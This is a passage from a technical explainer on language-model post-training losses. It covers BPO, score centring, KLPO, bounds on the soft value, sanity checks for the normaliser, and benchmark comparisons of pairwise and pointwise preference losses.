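Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems and tested it on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026. The other methods in the table are GRPO and three variants that limit the probability ratio in different ways:

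| Method | Average accuracy at best checkpoint |
|---|---|
| GRPO, wider upper clip | 39.5 |
| GSPO | 43.5 |
| DPPO | 46.4 |
| CISPO | 47.4 |
| BPO | 50.5 |

After 400 training steps, BPO scored 49.4 and DPPO, the next best, scored 45.5. The methods differed only in their policy loss. But the best checkpoints were chosen by their scores on these same competitions, and the baselines used settings from earlier papers, so BPO's 3-point lead over CISPO is less certain than its 11-point lead over GRPO. Every prompt had 16 responses, so the experiment doesn't test whether one response is enough.

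### Score centring

A simpler method multiplies each token's gradient, $\nabla\log\pi(a|s)$, by the final reward instead of the advantage. On average, this adds $\bar r(s)$ to the advantage of every token at a position. Like any baseline, this term leaves the expected gradient unchanged only if the text was sampled from $\pi$.

Suppose that, at the position after "no", the trainer now gives B and C probability 0.5 each, while the sampler gave them 0.6 and 0.4. The derivative of the chosen token's log-probability with respect to C's logit, the number that the network passes to the softmax for C, is 0.5 when the sampler chose C and −0.5 when it chose B. With the advantages as weights, the average update to this logit is $0.4\times1.2\times0.5+0.6\times0.8\times0.5=0.48$. With the final rewards, 2 for C and 0 for B, it is $0.4\times2\times0.5=0.40$.

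Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call the difference *drift*. It equals the average reward, 0.8, times the average derivative under the sampler, $-0.1$. Drift pulls the trainer towards the sampler regardless of which token earned the reward, just as a value that is too low adds imitation to the squared loss. They correct for it by subtracting the average derivative from each derivative. This is called score centering because statisticians call the gradient of a log-probability the *score*. The derivatives become 0.6 and −0.4, and the average update with the final rewards is $0.4\times2\times0.6=0.48$, the same as with the advantages. The average derivative is a sum over the vocabulary, so computing it doesn't require a critic.

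Subtracting a group's mean reward doesn't remove drift, because it only makes the rewards average to zero over the whole prompt. The expected reward is still above the mean after a promising partial answer and below it after a mistake. Marek and Ryabinin argue that drift is dangerous because the sampler is a slightly distorted copy of the trainer. The trainer moves towards this copy, the system copies the trainer's new weights to the sampler, and the error builds up.

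They tested this by giving the sampler much lower numerical precision than the trainer. All methods used rewards centred within groups. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an 8-bit floating-point sampler caused no trouble, and even the uncorrected gradient reached a training accuracy of 58%. When they also reduced the sampler's cache of earlier tokens to 4-bit floating point, the uncorrected gradient collapsed within 200 steps. Score centring reached 52%, and truncated importance sampling, which caps large ratios, 51%. With an 8-bit integer sampler and a 4-bit integer cache, score centring reached 30%, truncated importance sampling 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

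The result was different when the sampler used old checkpoints, which are the main concern with agents. In runs with Qwen3-0.6B where the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centring worked best when combined with importance sampling. Centring removes the drift, but it still measures which tokens go with high rewards under the old sampler. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatches severe because milder ones rarely separated the best methods in short runs, so the benefit in a well-maintained system is an extrapolation.

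### The KLPO update

KLPO applies the centred gradient to its token-level loss. The gradient of that loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t\left(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)}\right)\Big(\nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mu}\big[\nabla\log\pi(v|s_t)\big]\Big),$$

where the outer average is over prompts and the sampler's responses. The final reward varies with everything the sampler wrote after token $a_t$, but this adds only noise, since its average is $\bar r(s_t,a_t)$. Score centring has the same formula without the log-ratio. The log-ratio makes the update fade as the policy reaches its target. A follow-up to score centring, *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), instead adds a KL penalty for leaving the sampler.

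Zhang also derives a version that keeps BPO's single equation per response but drops $\bar r(x)$. This doesn't change the expected gradient, because $\bar r(x)$ multiplies a sum of centred gradients, which averages to zero. For the same reason, one can subtract any constant from the reward at each position. An error in DRO's $V(x)$ changes which policy training leads to, but here an error in the constant only adds noise, so one complete response per prompt gives an unbiased gradient.

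The KLPO paper contains derivations, proofs and code for the updates, but no experiments, and lists large-scale evaluation as a next step. The experiments with BPO and score centring both used groups of responses, so they don't test the single-response case. The main uncertainty is noise, because every token in a long response receives the same final reward. A single unlucky tool call late in an episode therefore lowers the weight on thousands of earlier tokens. Averaging over enough episodes removes this effect, but nobody has shown how many are needed.

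### What the KL term costs

The exact update needs the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Marek and Ryabinin calculate that storing these for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. They keep only the 128 most likely tokens and fill in the rest from the trainer's probabilities, rescaled to the right total. At four bytes per number, that takes about 34 gigabytes. Their run times were within 1% of the baselines', and keeping 32 tokens worked as well as keeping them all.

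Zhang compares this shortcut with two others:

| Method | Extra records per generated token | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Full sum | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary | Exact |
| Random draws | One or more extra tokens and their probabilities | Exact, but noisier |
| Top $K$ | The $K$ most likely tokens and their probabilities | Close if the other tokens have little probability |
| Binary | None | Approximate |

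The random draws take little compute because each is a single token from the sampler, with no continuation to generate and no reward to compute. They have to be independent of the response. If the response's own token were used as the draw, the two gradients in the update would cancel and the model would learn nothing. The version with one equation per response needs at least two draws per position, because using the same draw in the residual and in its gradient would bias the product. Reusing a response for another update requires new draws, which need either the old checkpoint or its stored probabilities.

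Zhang illustrates the binary method's error with three tokens. The sampler gives each a probability of 1/3, and the trainer gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If every response earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, but the uncorrected gradient still changes the logits of the first and last tokens by −0.167 and +0.167 per unit of learning rate. The full sum reduces both changes to zero, while BPO's binary weight (without the smoothing) leaves changes of −0.078 and +0.093, about half as large as the uncorrected ones. With the binary and top-$K$ methods, adding a constant to the rewards can therefore change the update again.

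### A different optimum

Multiplying the token targets in the example gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.550, 0.076 and 0.374. The response-level optimum gives them 0.433, 0.096 and 0.471. On the original objective, the token-level policy scores 1.116 and the optimum scores 1.143.

The optimal policy raises the probability of "no" as the first token to 0.567, whereas the token-level target lowers it to 0.450. The target lowers it because the old sampler's average reward is 0.8 after "no" and 1 after "yes", which makes the advantage of "no" negative. This average assumes that the old sampler also writes the second token. The optimal policy would choose C more often there, which gives "no" a soft value of 1.269. Another round of training would correct the direction, because the average reward after "no" is 1.66 with the new policy as the sampler.

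The two targets agree only if the logarithms of the token normalisers add up to the same total along every response to a prompt. Here the total is 0.005 for A and 0.474 for B and C. Fitting the response-level optimum token by token would require the soft value of every partial text, which final rewards alone don't provide. Each sampler also has its own target, so training on responses from several old checkpoints leads to a compromise between their targets that depends on how many responses came from each.

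### Random tool outputs

Like pairwise losses on whole conversations, BPO's equation assumes that nothing random happens between the model's tokens. When tool outputs are random, the advantages no longer add up to the reward minus its mean, and the difference is the same luck term. Zhang proves that this term adds a policy-independent quantity to the loss, so it doesn't change the expected gradient of either version of KLPO.

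A response-level target can be impossible to reach in this setting. Suppose an agent has only one possible action, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is 0 or 1. Every policy earns 0.5 on average. With $\beta=1$, the response-level formula gives a soft value of 0.620 and a target success rate of 73%, but the agent doesn't control the coin, so its success rate stays at 50%. The token-level method gives the only action an advantage of zero and leaves the policy unchanged.

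Both KLPO versions require complete responses, unfiltered by outcome. A system that discards episodes when they time out can violate this condition, because the episodes that finish may have higher rewards than the sampler's average. The exact results also no longer hold if each response's loss is divided by its length, as many training systems do by default.

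## Choosing a method and checking that the constraint holds

The choice of loss depends mainly on which responses the data contain for each prompt. A pairwise loss cancels the normaliser by comparing two responses to the same prompt, provided they are comparable. If there is only one response, the loss needs a value for the normaliser, and the options for obtaining it depend on whether you can sample new responses from the reference model and score them.

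### Choosing by data

| Data | Options | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | DPO; IPO if raters are nearly unanimous | Both responses share a prompt, a reference policy and $\beta$ | Leaves the level of the log-ratios undetermined |
| Several scored responses per prompt | REBEL or the group loss; the mean reward as $V$ | As above for the whole group; for the mean reward, the reference policy wrote the responses | At least two scored responses per prompt; the mean reward gives smaller policy changes |
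| One scored response, with a reference model and a scorer | QRPO; A*-PO | Few tied rewards (QRPO); some good responses among the reference samples (A*-PO) | Sampling and scoring before training; A*-PO also needs new responses during training |
| One scored response, with no way to score others | DRO-V | Similar prompts have similar soft values, and the value network can recognise them | A second network to train |
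| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels | KTO or BCO; DRO-V with labels as rewards | One threshold suits all prompts (KTO, BCO) | Little computation for KTO and BCO, but no guarantee of reaching $\pi^*$ |
| Long agent episodes, one per prompt | KLPO | Complete episodes, unfiltered by outcome | Extra token probabilities to store; no published experiments |

Someone who can sample and score new responses can also use a pairwise loss. QRPO, a single-response loss, needs at least one scored sample from the reference policy, and REBEL can pair that sample with the logged response. Matrenok and colleagues argue for separate targets anyway because, if a stronger model wrote the data, both responses in a pair may be better than anything the model being trained currently writes. A pairwise loss can still lower the probability of one of them, while a loss with a target for each response can raise both.

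A log with one response per prompt may also include statistics such as the fraction of earlier attempts that passed a test. Zhang lists such statistics as a direct way to supply the normaliser. With rewards of 1 and 0, the pass rate determines the soft value, so no second network is needed. The pass rate need not be exact. At $\beta=0.1$, using 20% when the true rate is 10% raises the value by only 0.069, which shifts the target log-ratios by 0.69. But the earlier attempts must come from the reference policy, because a better model's pass rate would make the value too high.

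For thumbs-up data from a deployed product, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends KTO, especially if one label dominates. KTO's default weights do not suit such unbalanced data. If 90% of responses are approved, the rule recommended by Ethayarajh and colleagues makes the weight on rejected responses six to nine times the weight on approved ones. If approval rates differ greatly between kinds of prompt, DRO-V has an advantage because it can learn a different value for each kind, although the evidence for it comes from small models.

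### Bounds on the soft value

A quick check on any proposed $V(x)$ compares it with the rewards of responses from the reference policy. The exponential function is convex, so the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is at least the exponential of the average of $r/\beta$. It is also at most $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\;\le\;V^*(x)\;\le\;r_{\max}(x).$$

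In the three-response example, where A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 2, the inequality is $0.9\le1.143\le2$ at $\beta=1$. A middle value of 0 would violate it because 0 is below the lower bound of 0.9.

The bounds also show when $V$ need not be precise. If $V$ lies between them, the error in a target log-ratio is at most $(r_{\max}-\bar r)/\beta$, where $\bar r$ is the mean reward. This maximum is 0.11 at $\beta=10$, where the mean reward would be accurate enough to use as $V$, but 11 at $\beta=0.1$.

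For small $\beta$ there is a better lower bound. Every term in the sum for $Z$ is positive, so keeping only one of them gives

$$V^*(x)\ge r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

for any response $y$. At $\beta=0.1$, C alone gives $2+0.1\log0.2=1.839$, which agrees with the soft value to three decimals. For a language model, one can group the responses by reward and use the probability of the whole group. A task with rewards of 1 and 0 and a pass rate of $p$ then has a soft value between $1+\beta\log p$ and 1.

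The mean reward is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the soft value only when the responses come from the reference policy. In the example, responses from $\pi^*$ have an average reward of 1.375, which is above the soft value. The mean reward of logged data from a stronger model is therefore not a valid lower bound.

### The average log-ratio under the reference policy

The average log-ratio over reference samples is a KL divergence with its sign reversed, so it cannot be positive for any policy:

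$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\le0.$$

A squared loss on single responses sets a target of $(r-V)/\beta$ for each log-ratio. If the average target over reference samples is positive, no probability distribution can meet all the targets.

In the example with $\beta=1$, the average target is $0.9-V$. If $V=0$, the average is 0.9, which no policy can achieve. If $V$ is the mean reward, the average is 0, which only $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can achieve. That policy's log-ratios are all zero, but the targets are 0.1, −0.9 and 1.1, so no policy meets these targets either. If $V=V^*$, the average is −0.243, and the optimal policy meets every target.

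This check can only show that $V$ is too low. $V=2$ is too high, since the target probabilities add up to only 0.425, but the average target is −1.1, which looks acceptable. Exponentiating the targets before averaging them over reference samples can detect errors in both directions, because the result estimates the sum of the target probabilities, which should be 1. But this amounts to estimating $Z$ by sampling, so it is unreliable when $\beta$ is small and good responses are rare.

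The inequality can also test the code that computes log-probabilities. Whatever the loss, the trained policy's average log-ratio on fresh reference samples cannot be positive, apart from sampling noise. A clearly positive average points to a bug, such as different sampling temperatures for the two models. For data from another source $\mu$, the average log-ratio is $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$, which can be positive. The log-ratios must also be summed over all tokens, because the inequality can fail for per-token averages.

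A similar test applies to token-level training. At each position, the log-ratio plus the loss's KL term should average to zero over tokens drawn from the sampler. Zhang shows that keeping only the top $K$ tokens underestimates the divergence, which makes the average negative. The average's distance from zero measures the error of the approximation.

### The mean residual

The residual is $r-V-\beta$ times the log-ratio. Averaging it over the responses to one prompt gives $V^\pi(x)-V(x)$, where $V^\pi$ is the value that fits the current policy best. This average should be near zero at the end of training. For a policy that has already been fitted to a fixed $V$, it shows the direction of the error:

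| $V$ in the example | Average target log-ratio | Sum of target probabilities | Mean residual after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 3.137 | 0.964 |
| 0.9, the mean reward | 0 | 1.275 | 0.175 |
| 1.143, the soft value | −0.243 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, the highest reward | −1.100 | 0.425 | −0.353 |

During training, a nonzero mean residual doesn't always indicate a problem. With the exact $V^*$ it equals

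$$\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*)\big].$$

If the reference policy wrote the data, this starts at −0.243 in the example and rises to zero as the policy reaches the optimum.

A mean residual of zero doesn't show that the constraint holds either, because a learned $V$ can follow $V^\pi$ at every step even if the policy never changes. It therefore helps to compare the variance of the residuals within each prompt with the variance of the rewards. In the example, the rewards have a variance of 0.49 under the reference policy. All of this variance remains in the residuals for an untrained policy, 24% for the policy fitted with $V=0$, and none for the optimal policy.

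Measuring this requires several scored responses for at least a sample of prompts. The rewards in the example have a standard deviation of 0.7, so estimating the mean residual of an untrained policy with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 50 responses. With one response per prompt, the residual can only be averaged over groups of similar prompts.

Some implementations divide each squared residual by the length of the response. Zhang shows that the best-fitting value is then a mean weighted by one over the length, so the check has to use the same weights. Suppose the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio is 1 for a response of 100 tokens and 0 for one of 1,000 tokens. The ordinary mean is 0.5, but the weighted mean is 0.909, because the short response has ten times the weight.

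The code should keep an estimate of $V^*$ fixed while it reuses the same data, but it has to recompute a group mean after every update. If the code computes the group mean only once, when all the log-ratios are zero, the group loss becomes the mean-reward method, which has a different optimum.

### Why the policy's own sum reveals nothing

Adding up the model's probabilities can't show whether the constraint holds, because the softmax makes them sum to one even when $V$ is wrong. A wrong $V$ affects only the sum of the targets. The policies fitted with $V=0$ and $V=2$ pass this test just as the optimal policy does.

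Sampling doesn't help, because the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses from the reference policy estimates the same sum. Its expected value is therefore one for any policy that gives positive probability only to responses the reference policy can produce.

### Testing on a problem small enough to enumerate

A mistake in the normaliser is easier to see with three responses than in a large training run, where nobody knows the optimal policy. Before training a large model, one can give the loss code a policy with three free scores, a reference policy and a list of rewards, and weight each response by its exact probability under $\mu$ to avoid sampling noise.

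With the example's numbers and $\beta=1$, the code for REBEL, the group loss or DRO-V should converge to probabilities of 0.433, 0.096 and 0.471. A learned $V$ should converge to 1.143. DPO should reach the same policy if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The optimum is different for IPO, at 0.506, 0.245 and 0.249, and for QRPO with its exact normaliser for these three responses, at 0.540, 0.196 and 0.264. KTO has no such reference answer, because $\pi^*$ does not minimise its loss.

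Three variations find most errors:

- Add 5 to every reward. The policy should not change, and a learned $V$ should rise by 5. With $V$ fixed at zero, the fitted probabilities become 0.507, 0.261 and 0.232, which are close to the untrained reference.
- Make the three responses equally common in the data. REBEL, the group loss and DRO-V should still return the same policy.
- Put the original prompt and the version with higher rewards in one batch. Code that pairs responses across prompts, or averages over the batch instead of the prompt, will now give wrong policies.

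The next step is to use a language model small enough that all its responses can be enumerated. With ten ordinary tokens, an end marker and at most four tokens before the marker, there are 11,111 possible responses. This is enough to test the token-level code, while still allowing $Z$ to be computed exactly and compared with a sampled or learned estimate. Summing the computed probabilities over all responses is also a useful check here, because the total exceeds one if the code forgets to include the probability of the end marker.

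With this small model, one can also reduce the data to one response per prompt and check whether the value network still converges to $V^*$. Passing these tests shows that the loss has the intended optimum, but not that a large model will reach it, since noise and shared gradients have much larger effects in a real run.

### Comparisons of pairwise and pointwise losses

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026) is the most careful comparison of the two kinds of loss. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues trained models with eight losses on preference pairs, which suit both kinds. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, which the paper calls pointwise, have separate terms for the preferred and the rejected response. ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds of a response, $\log(\pi/(1-\pi))$, in place of the log-ratio.

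Earlier papers had compared such losses under different training recipes. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every loss the same supervised fine-tuning first, added a $\beta$ to the losses that lacked one, and tuned each loss over at least six values of $\beta$ and usually several learning rates. The table gives the best length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two Llama models, and average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for two Qwen2.5 models:

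| Loss | Type | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
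| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On Llama 8B and Qwen 14B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. The same was true of Mistral 7B on chat benchmarks. The differences were small or inconsistent on the other two models in the table. They were also small or inconsistent on an easier summarisation task, where models trained with seven of the eight losses won more than 90% of comparisons.

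Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the split between pairwise and pointwise losses with all 70 ways of dividing eight losses into two groups of four. On Llama 8B, it gave the smallest possible p-value, 1/70 or 0.014, on all four measures. This doesn't isolate the effect of comparing responses, since the losses also differ in other ways. Comparisons between pairwise and pointwise losses that use the same score are more convincing. ORPO, which is pairwise, uses the same score as ASFT, which is pointwise, and leads it by 7.4 points on Llama 8B. With the score from AlphaPO, another relative of DPO, the pairwise form leads by 0.2 points on Qwen 7B and 2.4 on Qwen 14B.

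None of the four pointwise losses estimates a normaliser for the prompt. APO-Zero and ASFT use a threshold of zero for every prompt. The pairwise version of NCA has its minimum where $\beta$ times the preferred response's log-ratio is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, also for every prompt. Cal-DPO adds two squared terms to a DPO loss. Up to scale, these are DRO's squared residuals with $V=0$ and rewards of ½ for the preferred response and −½ for the rejected one.

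The experiments therefore compare pairwise losses with pointwise losses that use one constant for all prompts. They don't show how a loss with a good estimate of $V^*(x)$ would have done, because DRO, QRPO and KTO were not among the eight tested. As in the KTO tests, the labels come from preference pairs, so a shared constant does less harm than it would with user ratings.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to *prompt bias*, the average score the model gives to a prompt's responses. A pairwise loss does not depend on this average, whereas a pointwise loss generally pushes it up or down. They suggest that moving the average uses some of the model's capacity, which a pairwise loss leaves free for difficult comparisons.

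To test this, they trained very small networks on artificial pairs and added 0.9 to the quality scores of both responses for half of the prompts. All the losses were equally accurate without this addition, but with it the pairwise losses were more accurate in networks with three hidden units. The gap closed in networks with more than four. The pointwise losses also reduced the prompt bias more, as predicted.

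This supports the explanation for a scoring network, but its outputs don't have to form a probability distribution, so the experiment has no normaliser. In a language model, the KL-penalised objective gives the average log-ratio a correct value, and learning that value doesn't necessarily waste capacity. Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing the bias helps.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) finds smaller differences. It estimates that changing the DPO loss shifts scores by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 50 for changing model size. In its main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, the losses with a reference policy scored within 1.2 points of each other. SimPO, which has no reference policy, scored 38.7% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, while KTO scored 51.2%. On a second task, SimPO rose from last to second and KTO stayed third. KTO's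 standard deviation across three training runs was 1.8 points, so a 1-point difference between two losses is weak evidence that one is better.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports similar results from a task that teaches a model new facts through synthetic preference pairs. At their best checkpoints, DPO scored 56.0, KTO 56.1 and IPO 55.7. By the end of training, DPO and KTO had lost less than 2 points and IPO had lost almost 10. These results come from a single run per loss, and the IPO code divided log-likelihoods by response length, which the derivation of IPO doesn't allow. The drop may therefore come from the implementation rather than from IPO.
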